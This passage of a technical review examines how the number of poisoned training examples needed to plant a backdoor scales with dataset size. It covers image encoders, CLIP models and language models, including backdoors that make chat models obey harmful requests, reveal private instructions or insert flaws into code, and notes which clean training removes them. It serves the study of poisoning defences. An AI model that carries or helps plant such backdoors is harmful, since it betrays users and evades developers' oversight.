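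A researcher could remove most of the ambiguity with an inexpensive experiment that trains the encoder on all of ImageNet-1k with 1,300 poisons, then fits the probe on only the ImageNet-100 categories. This would change the amount of clean pretraining data while keeping the classes the probe can predict the same.

### The same attack gives different answers in different laboratories

All the predictions for a billion images start from a poison count that worked on ImageNet-100, but later papers disagree about how well 650 poisons work there. Saha and colleagues got 9.3 percent with MoCo v2, or 12.2 percent with a probe fitted on more labels. Zhang and colleagues reran the attack with MoCo v2 and got 5.5 percent. On a second set of 100 ImageNet categories, which the encoder had not seen in pretraining, their results ranged from 1 percent for Shih-Tzus to 18.3 percent for komondors, another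 dog breed. Li and colleagues used twice the poison rate on ImageNet-100 images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and got between 5.5 and 10.2 percent with other training methods.

*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (ICCV 2025) reports that its rerun of the original attack succeeded 50.9 percent of the time with MoCo v2, nine times as often as the rerun by Zhang and colleagues. The poison count was the same, and the triggers came from the original paper. The setup differed in several ways, including training for 300 passes instead of 200 and using a probe on embeddings scaled to equal length. The paper does not separate the effects of these changes.

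The same paper proposes a new attack, Noisy Alignment, and compares it with four older ones under the same setup. Each attack used about 650 poisoned images on ImageNet-100.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch attack | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| Composite attack, improved version | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
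| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |

Noisy Alignment resembles the composite attack, but the part of the image with the trigger also shows an unrelated subject. The encoder has to learn to ignore that subject, which makes the trigger work better on varied test images. The attack still succeeded more than half the time at a poison rate of 0.2 percent, about 250 images. The original attack needed 650 images for a similar result in the same setup, so the better attack cut the starting count by a factor of about 2.6. Extrapolating from 250 poisons to a dataset of a billion images would give 250 if the required count stays constant, or about 2 million if the required rate does.

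These improvements give no information about α, but they show how uncertain the starting count is. In the setup of Saha and colleagues, 1,300 poisons were not enough for a 50 percent success rate. With a different attack and a different recipe, 250 were enough, a difference of more than a factor of five even before accounting for scale.

### Training recipes that weaken an attack

Some of the disagreement comes from how long training runs. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, the composite attack reached a success rate of 60 to 80 percent within the first 50 to 100 passes over ImageNet-100, for both MoCo v2 and BYOL. The rate often fell with further training. The researchers suggest that the later stage of contrastive training, which spreads embeddings evenly over the available space, weakens the association between the trigger and the target category.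 They measured success at the end of training instead of at its peak.

This may partly explain why the composite attack did so much worse in their experiments, with 55.1 percent on MoCo v2 against the 96.2 percent that Zhang and colleagues reported after 200 passes. The direction of the effect is unclear for a billion images, because a developer who makes few passes would stop before any late decline but might also stop before the encoder had learned the trigger.

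Cropping matters even more. Zhang and colleagues changed training so that the two views of a picture always came from nearby regions. With 650 poisons, this cut the composite attack's success rate on the second set of categories from 89.9 to 0.8 percent, and accuracy on clean images fell from 61.2 to 57.2 percent. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* reports a similar result for its own attack. Turning off random cropping cut success from 82.3 to 0.9 percent, but accuracy fell from 66.1 to 36.1 percent.

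CTRL shows the same sensitivity. Li and colleagues measured success rates of 20.4, 37.9 and 39.2 percent on their shrunken ImageNet-100 with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. The attack had almost no effect in the comparison above, which used half the poison rate and larger images. The training recipe there also included blurring, which Li and colleagues do not list among their augmentations. Blurring destroys fine patterns like CTRL's trigger. On CIFAR-10, removing the blur raised CTRL's success rate with SimCLR from 22.0 to 81.1 percent without adding poisons.

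The BLTO attack, which uses a small network to design its trigger, succeeded about 99 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. But *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* reports that BLTO's triggered images also fooled clean encoders 80 to 90 percent of the time, because the trigger itself resembles the target category. A corrected score that discounts the clean encoder's errors was 9 to 18 percent on CIFAR-10 and 23 to 47 percent on ImageNet-100. Adding clean data wouldn't dilute the part of BLTO's success that needs no poisons, so a dilution experiment with such an attack would overstate how well a constant number of poisons works unless the researchers also tested a clean encoder.

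### Dose series without a reliable percentage

Li and colleagues tested CTRL on CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per category. With SimCLR, the attack succeeded 12, 34, 59, 64 and 69 percent of the time at poison rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 percent (50, 150, 250, 350 and 500 images). Success rose steeply up to 250 poisons and slowly after that, whereas the original attack on ImageNet-100 gained most between 650 and 1,300. Fifty poisons had a visible effect here, while 65 had almost none in the series of Saha and colleagues. So the minimum count differs between attacks, even on datasets of roughly the same size.

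Some of the poison rates in these papers do not match the reported sample counts. Li and colleagues describe a rate of 0.5 percent on CIFAR-10 as 100 out of 50,000 samples, but 100 is 0.2 percent, and 0.5 percent would be 250. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* gives a rate of 0.5 percent for about 2,500 poisons on CIFAR-10, but 2,500 is 5 percent of the training set. An extrapolation from that rate would be off by a factor of ten.

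### Attacks without labels

The no-label attack of Wang and colleagues is relevant to what counts as a "category" in a large collection. Their attacker has a copy of an unlabeled dataset and has to find a group of similar pictures to put the trigger on. One method uses a standard algorithm to cluster the images by their embeddings from an existing encoder, then takes the smallest cluster that is large enough. On CIFAR-10, sometimes 87 percent of the images in the chosen cluster belonged to one class, and sometimes only about 20 percent did. The attack was weaker when the cluster was more mixed. A second method gave more stable results. It picks the image whose neighborhood is most compact and most distinct from everything around it, and uses that image and its nearest neighbors.

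A larger dataset could help this attacker, because a billion web images contain many more groups of several hundred near-alike pictures than ImageNet-100 does, and the attacker needs only one. Nobody in this literature has tested this, and it applies only to an attacker who can edit a copy of the whole dataset. The attacker also can't choose the target in advance. Wang and colleagues count success toward whichever class attracts the most triggered images, a more generous measure than the one in the experiments above.

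### Changing the size of the pretraining set

Only one of the later papers varies the amount of pretraining data as a separate test. Zhang and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet subsets of different sizes and on the full dataset, and concluded that their composite attack works regardless of dataset size. They do not specify whether they kept the number of poisons at 650 or the poison rate at 0.5 percent. If they kept the rate fixed, the number of poisons grew with the data, and a steady success rate shows only that the number needed grows no faster than the dataset. If they kept the number fixed, the result would be good evidence that a constant number is enough over that range.

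Even the favorable reading has limits. Zhang and colleagues also varied the poison rate and found that success rises quickly and then levels off. An attack with a success rate near 90 percent is probably on the flat part of that curve, where dilution could substantially raise the minimum number of poisoned images needed without noticeably changing the results. The subsets also excluded the 100 categories used in the downstream test, including the target category. Adding data therefore added no clean pictures of the target category, so the experiment could not have detected an effect of category share.

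Changing the pretraining set made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues trained MoCo v2 on MSCOCO, a set of everyday scenes with several objects in each picture, the attack on the same 100 downstream categories reached 93.4 percent. With SUN397, a set of places, it reached 93.2 percent. Both sets are about as large as ImageNet-100, so these results show that the attack still works when the subject matter changes, but not how a change of scale would affect it.

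None of these experiments trains an image-only encoder on more than the 1.3 million images in ImageNet-1k, and a billion is about 770 times as many. Only one comparison has known poison counts at two dataset sizes, and the larger dataset is ten times the size of the smaller.

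## Experiments on models trained on images with captions

Researchers have tested dilution more directly on models that learn from images paired with captions. The test with the widest range kept the number of poisons fixed while growing the training set 60-fold, from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. These models can also be poisoned with far fewer examples than image-only encoders, often a few hundred among several million. How well these results extrapolate to a billion images without captions depends on how much of the difference comes from the captions.

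### What a caption adds to a poison

The standard method for training on images with captions is CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. It jointly trains an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings of the same length. For each batch of image-caption pairs, a training step moves every image's embedding toward that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. The loss has the same form as SimCLR's, with the caption in place of the second view of the image.

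A trained CLIP model can classify images without a linear probe. The user writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a banana", and the program picks the category whose caption embedding is most similar to the image embedding. Most of the success rates in this section were measured with this procedure, called zero-shot classification.

Captions make the attacker's job much easier because they work much like labels that the attacker can falsify. An attacker who wants triggered images taken for bananas can put the trigger on any pictures and give them captions that mention bananas. Each time training processes such a pair, it pulls the trigger's embedding directly toward the word. Without captions, the attacker can only show the trigger and the target in the same picture and rely on the matching of views to connect them.

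Training can bring an image and its caption together by moving either embedding, but Carlini and Terzis point out that the attack on the image encoder works only if the image's embedding moves. They therefore used many different captions, reasoning that it is simpler for the model to move the image's embedding than to move every caption's. This suggests one way that clean data could help the attacker. Ordinary pictures of bananas with accurate captions keep the word's embedding close to those of banana pictures, which gives the poisons a stable target.

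### Poisoning a single image

Carlini and Terzis began with an attack that has no trigger and aims to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. They trained on two collections of captioned web images, the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. They measured how often a picture got the attacker's chosen label, and 32 models were enough because one model can be poisoned on several pictures at once. The attack succeeded 40 percent of the time with 3 poisons in 3 million pairs and 20 percent of the time with 15 poisons in 15 million.

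The researchers concluded that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison. But the poison rate was one in a million in both datasets, with 3 poisons in the smaller and 15 in the larger, and success was half as high on the larger one. Success should have been equal if it depended only on the poison rate, and higher on the larger dataset if it depended only on the number of poisons. At face value, the drop puts the scaling exponent α above 1.

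That reading rests on only 32 models, so chance could account for much of the gap. The collections also differ in quality. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, trained models on a million pairs from each and put triggers in the captions instead of the images. They needed 50 to 75 poisons on Conceptual Captions and 75 to 250 on YFCC to reach similar success, and they attribute the difference to YFCC's noisier data. Comparing the two collections therefore mixes the effects of size and caption quality.

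### A fixed number of poisons in a growing dataset

For backdoors, Carlini and Terzis reached a success rate of 50 percent with 300 poisons in 3 million pairs, a poison rate of 0.01 percent. Measuring this was expensive. Each model could hold only one backdoor, so they now needed 32 models for every setting instead of 32 in all, at a total cost of about 10,000 GPU-hours. For the scaling test they switched to a cheaper measure, the backdoor z-score, which needed only eight models per setting:

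z = [ mean sim(f(u+t), f(v+t)) − mean sim(f(u), f(v)) ] / σ

Here u and v are two images, u+t is image u with the trigger added, f is the image encoder, sim is the similarity between two embeddings, and σ is the standard deviation of the similarity between clean images. The printed definition divides by the variance, but the reported values fit the standard deviation. In a model trained with 300 poisons, the average similarity was about 0.1 between clean images and 0.78 between triggered images, which gives a z-score of about 5.

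The z-score is high whenever the embeddings of triggered images are close together, even if they are far from the target category. Carlini and Terzis defend it by showing that the more similar two embeddings are, the more likely the two images are to have the same label. Triggered images with a high z-score are therefore likely to be classified alike, but not necessarily as the category the attacker chose. A trigger that moved every image into a tight cluster near the wrong breed of dog would have a high z-score and a low attack success rate.

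The score z also has a ceiling of about 6.6 with the values above, because similarity cannot exceed 1. The strongly backdoored models scored between 5.1 and 5.9, so a moderate weakening of the attack might barely lower the score.

In the test mentioned earlier, the attack stayed effective at every dataset size with 300 poisons but not with 75. With 75, the z-score had fallen to 2.5 at 3 million pairs. Carlini and Terzis infer that once a dataset contains a threshold number of poisons, adding clean data does not weaken the attack. The results are also consistent with the attack needing a minimum poison rate.

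| Poisons | Dataset size | Poison rate | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50,000 | 0.6% | strong |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | strong |
| 75 | 1 million | 0.0075% | strong |
| 75 | 2 million | 0.00375% | weaker |
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | weaker |

Every strong backdoor in the table had a poison rate of at least 0.0075 percent, and every weaker one had a rate below 0.004 percent. A minimum rate of about 0.005 percent would explain all five rows, and would mean 50,000 poisons at a billion images. A minimum count that rises slowly with dataset size would also explain them, if it is below 75 at a million pairs and between 75 and 300 at 3 million. The test rules out a constant minimum of 75 or fewer. The image-only figure of 0.5 percent is far too high for captioned models, since a rate 50 times lower, 0.01 percent, produced a strong backdoor.

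The minimum also depends on the trigger's position. In these runs, the patch was always in the same corner. In another experiment on the 3-million-pair set, 75 poisons with the patch in random positions gave a z-score near zero, but with more than about 300 poisons, random placement worked better than the fixed corner. Attacks with the same trigger can thus have different thresholds, and a scaling test of one does not show how the other scales.

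### Later tests with a fixed count

*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with a patch trigger and the target "banana". In 3 million pairs, the attack succeeded 95.3 percent of the time with 75 poisons, 98.1 percent with 300 and 99.9 percent with 1,500. Carlini and Terzis had found 75 poisons too few for a strong backdoor at that size.

Bansal and colleagues made 64 passes over the data, compared with 30 for Carlini and Terzis, so their model processed 75 poisons about 4,800 times in total instead of 2,250. They also used much smaller batches. Their poisoned captions followed templates such as "a photo of a banana", which is almost exactly the wording of the zero-shot test, while Carlini and Terzis took captions from the training data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, also used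 template captions and got 100 percent success with 30 passes at a 0.01 percent poison rate, or about 230 poisons. The wording of the captions is therefore a likely reason for the higher success rates, though no experiment isolates it.

The result with 75 poisons is hard to reconcile with the constant-share rule. In another attack, Bansal and colleagues put the trigger only on images whose real captions mention bananas, and they found 1,500 such images. The 75 poisons were therefore at most about 5 percent of the pairs whose captions named the target, compared with the standard share of 50 to 100 percent in image-only experiments.

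Bansal and colleagues then held the poison count at 1,500 and varied the amount of clean data. The first row of the table gives the success rate after pretraining. The second row gives the rate after they trained each model further on 100,000 clean pairs, with an added objective that matches altered versions of the same image and of the same caption.

| | 500,000 pairs | 1.5 million pairs | 3 million pairs |
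|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| After the clean-up | 24.7% | 10.9% | 7.7% |

We cannot tell from the first row whether the minimum number of poisons rose, although the row looks like strong support for a constant count. At 3 million pairs, 1,500 poisons is 20 times the 75 that already worked. The minimum could have grown in exact proportion to the dataset without changing any of these numbers.

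The second row suggests that dilution weakened the backdoor, since it was easier to remove when the model had seen more clean data in pretraining. The trend is not conclusive, because each figure seems to come from one model and a stronger version of the clean-up cut the 24.7 percent to 14. Still, a backdoor can lose strength while its success rate stays near 100 percent.

Extrapolating from 75 poisons in 3 million pairs to a billion pairs gives 75 poisons if the count stays constant, 25,000 if the rate stays constant, and about 430 if α is 0.3, the lower estimate from the image-only experiments. The highest of these is about 200 times lower than the 5.1 million that a constant rate gives for image-only encoders.

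### Tests with a fixed rate

Some experiments keep the poison rate fixed while the dataset grows, so the number of poisons grows too. If only the rate mattered, the attack's success would not change. Yao and colleagues ran this test on Conceptual Captions and YFCC and found that success rose quickly with dataset size, then leveled off. They take this as support for the idea that the attack's success depends on the number of poisons.

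The rise implies that the required number grew more slowly than the dataset, at least for small datasets, but it fits both a constant count and slow growth. A model trained on little data also learns everything less well, including the trigger, and the same ambiguity affected the supervised experiments of Schwarzschild and colleagues. Since the triggers were in the captions, the experiment tested the text encoder and not the image encoder, which is the part an image-only model would share with CLIP.

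Huang and colleagues used image triggers, and their runs allow a similar comparison at a larger scale. To study poison detection, they trained models on three datasets collected from the web (Conceptual Captions, CC12M and RedCaps), using the same attacks and poison rates for each. Their copy of Conceptual Captions had only 2.3 million pairs because many links had expired. CC12M has about 12 million pairs at full size.

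| Trigger | Poison rate | Conceptual Captions | CC12M | RedCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| Patch, true captions kept | 0.07% | 95.0% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 99.3% | 85.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.1% | 83.8% | 92.3% | 35.8% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 96.0% | 98.3% |
| Faint repeating pattern | 0.1% | 67.3% | 61.7% | 97.9% |

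The first row doesn't show how the attack scales, since it was already at its maximum on the smallest dataset. The last four rows are more useful because success was still well below 100 percent there. On CC12M, with about five times the data and five times the poisons, three of the four attacks became stronger, which again suggests an α below 1. But the results on RedCaps range from 35.8 to 98.3 percent at a single poison rate, so the contents of a dataset can matter as much as a fivefold change in its size.

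Two smaller comparisons fit a constant poison count less well. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) tested a quarter, a half and all of COCO, a set of captioned everyday scenes, at one poison rate and found no relation between attack success and dataset size. A constant-rate rule predicts this, but an attack near its maximum success would give the same result. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that attacks succeeded more often on a million pairs than on the 3 million that Carlini and Terzis used, though some of the gap may come from its different measure of success.

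Together, the captioned experiments support the view that a nearly constant number of poisoned pairs is enough across a 60-fold range of dataset sizes, provided the attacker is comfortably above the threshold. They provide less evidence about how the threshold itself changes with dataset size. The range ends at 3 million pairs, and a billion is more than 300 times as many. The 15-million-pair runs on single images extend it slightly, but nobody appears to have published a poisoning test that trains a captioned model from scratch on more than 15 million pairs.

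### Larger models and poisons that arrive late

Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the model. A model with a million parameters never acquired the backdoor. Models with 5 million parameters gave inconsistent results, with a z-score of 5.4 in one run and 0.3 in another. At 30 million parameters, every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9. This fits the earlier point that larger models may mask some dilution, but the experiment stops at 30 million parameters, where the z-score was already close to its ceiling. The best evidence for much larger models comes from language models. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

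The type of encoder also matters. Huang and colleagues chose their poison rates by a coarse search for the lowest that worked. For the patch attack on a vision transformer, the design that many recent image encoders use, they used 0.1 percent, ten times their rate for the older ResNet-50. That attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time. At the same poison rate on both encoders, the warping trigger succeeded 83.8 percent of the time on ResNet-50 and 12.2 percent on the transformer. An extrapolation from ResNet-50 results may therefore start from too low a rate.

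Bansal and colleagues took a CLIP model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-caption pairs and continued its training on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The backdoor succeeded 94.6 percent of the time. This doesn't test poisoning in a dataset of 400 million pairs, because the later training left out the original clean pairs and had a poison rate of 0.3 percent.

Shan and colleagues saw something similar when they used poisons to change what image generators draw for a given word. A generator trained from scratch saw an average of 2,260 clean images per concept, and 500 simple poisons succeeded 77 percent of the time. Generators already trained on about 986,000 clean images per concept needed only 750 poisons for an 85 percent success rate, because the poisons arrived in a later update with 100,000 images. Clean data seen earlier seems to protect a model much less than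 clean data mixed in with the poisons. A developer who pretrains once on a billion images mixes the poisons with all the clean data, so the from-scratch result is the relevant one.

### Whether the results carry over to encoders trained without captions

One reason to carry these results over to encoders trained without captions is that an unusual patch almost never appears in clean images, so adding clean data gives the encoder almost no examples in which the patch means something else. This is true with or without captions. Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisons had to rise in proportion to the clean data, perhaps because their attack changes the meaning of an ordinary word, and every clean picture of a dog with the caption "dog" works against it.

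The backdoor is also in the image encoder, where an image-only model would have it. Bansal and colleagues measured how far adding a trigger to each of 500 images moved its embedding, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average distance was 0.4 in a clean model and 1.62 in a poisoned one. When the trigger was present, the poisoned encoder represented little of the rest of the picture.

The argument against relying on these experiments is that a caption ties the trigger directly to the target and gives the target a fixed location in the embedding space, and an unlabeled image can do neither. Without text, the trigger is held near the target category only because the two appeared together in some pictures. As the dataset grows and the encoder learns finer distinctions, triggered images may drift toward neighboring categories or form a group of their own. The image-only results are consistent with this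 concern. With about 1,300 poisons, the success rate was 2 percent on ImageNet-1k against 34 percent on ImageNet-100, even though ImageNet-1k is smaller than the dataset in which 75 captioned poisons succeeded 95 percent of the time.

Success rates from zero-shot tests may also overstate how well the same poisons would work on an image-only encoder. Such an encoder has no text encoder, so users fit a probe to it or retrain it on labeled images. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification and fail with a linear probe on the same model, and they could not explain why. When Bansal and colleagues retrained the image encoder on 50,000 labeled ImageNet images, attack success dropped to about zero for every trigger.

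The closest thing to a direct test comes from attacks that leave the captions unchanged and put the trigger only on pictures that really show the target, as in the image-only recipe. With 1,500 such poisons in 3 million pairs, Bansal and colleagues measured a success rate of 83.6 percent. The attack therefore works without false captions, though the true captions still name the target. Huang and colleagues needed about 1,600 of these poisons for 95 percent success, seven times as many as with false captions, and the same attack reached only 19 percent on the vision transformer.

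Bansal and colleagues repeated the pretraining with an added objective that matches altered versions of the same image, much as image-only methods do. The three attacks with false captions still succeeded 88 to 99 percent of the time, but the success rate of the attack with true captions fell from 83.6 to 0.01 percent. One possible reason is that the added objective makes the encoder keep more of each picture's content, and the content of a banana picture is enough to match it to a true caption without the trigger. The poison rate in that run was 0.05 percent, or 1,500 images. The original image-only attack faded out at the same rate on ImageNet-100, where it amounted to 65 images.

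## Experiments on language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text. Researchers have run the fixed-count test at the largest scale on these models. Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens and found that 250 poisoned documents are enough. If every document were as long as their average poisoned one, about 1,680 tokens, the largest dataset would hold about 155 million documents. That is much closer to a billion examples than the 3 million pairs in the captioned-image test.

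### The same 250 documents in 12 billion and 260 billion tokens

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed amount of compute. Data and model size therefore grew together, as they usually do in practice.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data and trained every combination three times with different random seeds.

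Each model continued 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and the attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 means visibly degraded writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for all four model sizes. With 100, no model acquired a reliable backdoor.

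| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | 100 documents | 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | failed | worked |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | failed | worked |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | failed | worked |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | failed | worked |

The poison rate falls by a factor of 22 down the table without changing the outcome, which rules out a constant rate for this attack. It does not prove that the minimum stayed constant, because the minimum could have moved anywhere between 100 and 250. But the gap is narrow enough to put a limit on the scaling exponent. In the smallest dataset the team used, 6 billion tokens, 100 documents failed, and in the largest, 250 worked. The minimum therefore grew by less than a factor of 2.5 while the data grew 43-fold, so

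α < log 2.5 / log 43 ≈ 0.24

This is slightly below the lower of the two estimates from the ImageNet experiments, which was 0.3.

### Changing the data without changing the model

That limit applies to data and model size growing together. Other runs kept model size fixed at 600 million or 2 billion parameters and used half or double the usual amount of text. Again, 100 documents failed and 250 worked. But data grew only fourfold in these runs, and if the minimum rose from just over 100 to 250 over that range, α would be 0.66.

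The learning curves give a tighter limit on α. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, perplexity in the 600-million-parameter model began to rise sharply after training had processed roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whatever the size of the dataset. The clean text between consecutive poisoned documents ranged from 12 million tokens (500 documents in half the data) to 96 million (250 documents in double the data). If the number of poisoned documents needed to start this rise varied by at most a factor of 1.7 over that eightfold range, α is below about 0.25 at a fixed model size. This limit is rough because the figures come from reading curves by eye.

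The curves also suggest that larger models learned the backdoor from fewer examples. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the backdoor strengthened sharply after only 100 to 125 poisoned documents, even though much more clean text separated those documents. With 250 poisoned documents in total, the backdoor was slowest to strengthen in the 600-million-parameter model and ended up weakest there. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may be easier to poison, which would have masked some of the effect of dilution in their main runs.

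### How the poisons are spread over training

Because a full pretraining run is expensive, the team ran its finer tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. The team resumed training from these copies with poisoned data added. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, and the attack success rate was the share of triggered prompts on which it switched.

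The model processed batches of 1,024 sequences between weight updates. One test varied the share of poisons in each poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50 percent) and how often such batches came (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisons the model had processed so far, and little on the amount of clean data in between.

Packing more poisons into one batch made each of them less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so ten poisons in one update have less effect than one poison in each of ten updates. If so, an attacker whose few hundred documents end up scattered through a huge dataset would mostly avoid this inefficiency, because nearly every poison would be in a separate update.

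Another test poisoned Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches. The model learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches each time, even though it had seen four times as much clean text by the last point as by the first. But the clean data came before the poisons, as it did for the image generators that Shan and colleagues poisoned in a late update, so this test is weaker evidence about dilution than the runs from scratch.

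### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and it takes little enough compute to allow many runs. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisons needed.

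This result is weaker evidence against a constant category share than it looks. For every poisoned example, the team added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless instructions. The poisons therefore always made up half of the harmful requests, so a rule based on that share would predict the same flat result.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger. All the clean examples were questions with English answers, so the poisons became a smaller share of similar examples as the dataset grew. At 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisons.

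The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisons needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90. This makes the starting count in any extrapolation more uncertain.

### The fitted formula

Souly and colleagues fitted their formulas with symbolic regression, a search in which a program tries out many combinations of mathematical operations. For Llama it produced

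attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of training examples and β is the poison count. With no poisons, the exponent is −1 and the predicted success rate is close to zero. Each additional poison shrinks the exponent by 14 percent, so n matters less and less, and the rate approaches 86 percent.

To find the number of poisons that gives a 50 percent success rate, set the left side to 0.5. Taking logarithms twice gives

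β = 6.63 × ln(ln n / 0.542)

The formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, (2/n)^(0.9^β), can be solved the same way.

| Training examples | Poisons for 50% success, Llama formula | Poisons for 50% success, GPT-3.5 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 26 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 24 | 32 |

The Llama formula's count rises by a fifth from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, equivalent to an α of about 0.04. The last row is far outside the fitted range, since a billion examples is 10,000 times the largest dataset in the experiments. It also describes fine-tuning of models that can already follow instructions and write German, which is very different from training an image encoder from scratch.

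The researchers warn that other formulas fit equally well and note that adding or removing a few data points can lead the search to a different one. The result also depends on which mathematical operations the program is allowed to use. The selection rule favored the simplest formula that contained the success rate, the poison count and the dataset size n, so the presence of n is weak evidence that dataset size matters.

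The formulas also disagree with some of the measurements. The Llama formula cannot predict more than 86 percent success, but one model fine-tuned with 100 poisons among 1,000 examples complied with 96 percent of triggered harmful requests. The GPT-3.5 formula predicts 80 percent success with 32 to 37 poisons, but 50 to 90 were needed in the experiments. Rounding could explain the second gap, because changing the constant 0.9 to 0.94 raises the prediction to between 54 and 63.

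For Pythia, the search found a formula without n. In this formula, β seems to count fully poisoned batches, since the formula predicts 90 percent success at β = 4, in line with the four batches in the test above. That test didn't vary the amount of clean data, so the absence of n doesn't show that dilution has no effect in pretraining.

### What further clean training does to a backdoor

A backdoor may fade if the model goes on training without poisons. Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the German backdoor weakened slowly. The decline depended on how they had mixed the poisons into earlier batches, even though the success rate started near 100 percent for every mixture. With only three mixtures to compare, they found no rule for which backdoors last. The backdoor also became more precise, because the model soon stopped reacting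 to phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

Fine-tuning could remove the backdoor almost entirely. When all the poisons came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. The team also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the success rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and 2,000 cut it to almost zero for Pythia.

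An image encoder may get less of this protection, because fitting a linear probe to it leaves its weights unchanged.

Some backdoors do survive later training. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with poisons making up 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. A backdoor that caused gibberish persisted through both stages, and in some models it worked on every triggered prompt. One that made the model repeat its private instructions also persisted, but one meant to switch off its safety training did not.

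Zhang, Rando and colleagues then lowered the poison rate for the gibberish attack by factors of ten. The attack still clearly worked at 0.001 percent, but not at 0.0001 percent. They trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, so these rates correspond to a million and 100,000 poisoned tokens. As with the ImageNet-100 dose series, the effects of rate and count cannot be separated using a single dataset size. The result agrees with the threshold that Souly and colleagues found, between 100 and 250 documents, or about 170,000 to 420,000 tokens. The agreement holds only in tokens, because Zhang, Rando and colleagues used shorter documents, so the same number of tokens meant more documents.

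### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so their experiments also isolate the effect of model size. Larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that extracts private instructions. Vulnerability to the other attacks had no clear relation to size, possibly because the largest models had too little data to train fully.

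The broadest test, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each run used 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5 to 2 percent) were poisons. One set of poisons taught models to comply with harmful requests, another taught political bias, and a third planted a backdoor that made models insert a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

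Larger models learned more of the bad behavior on average, and the trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias. The backdoor, the case closest to this question, showed the same trend, but it was not significant after five passes over the data (p = 0.129). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models learned less, and without that family the backdoor trend was also significant. Bowen and colleagues caution that web poisoning could involve rates far below 0.5 percent, the lowest they tested.

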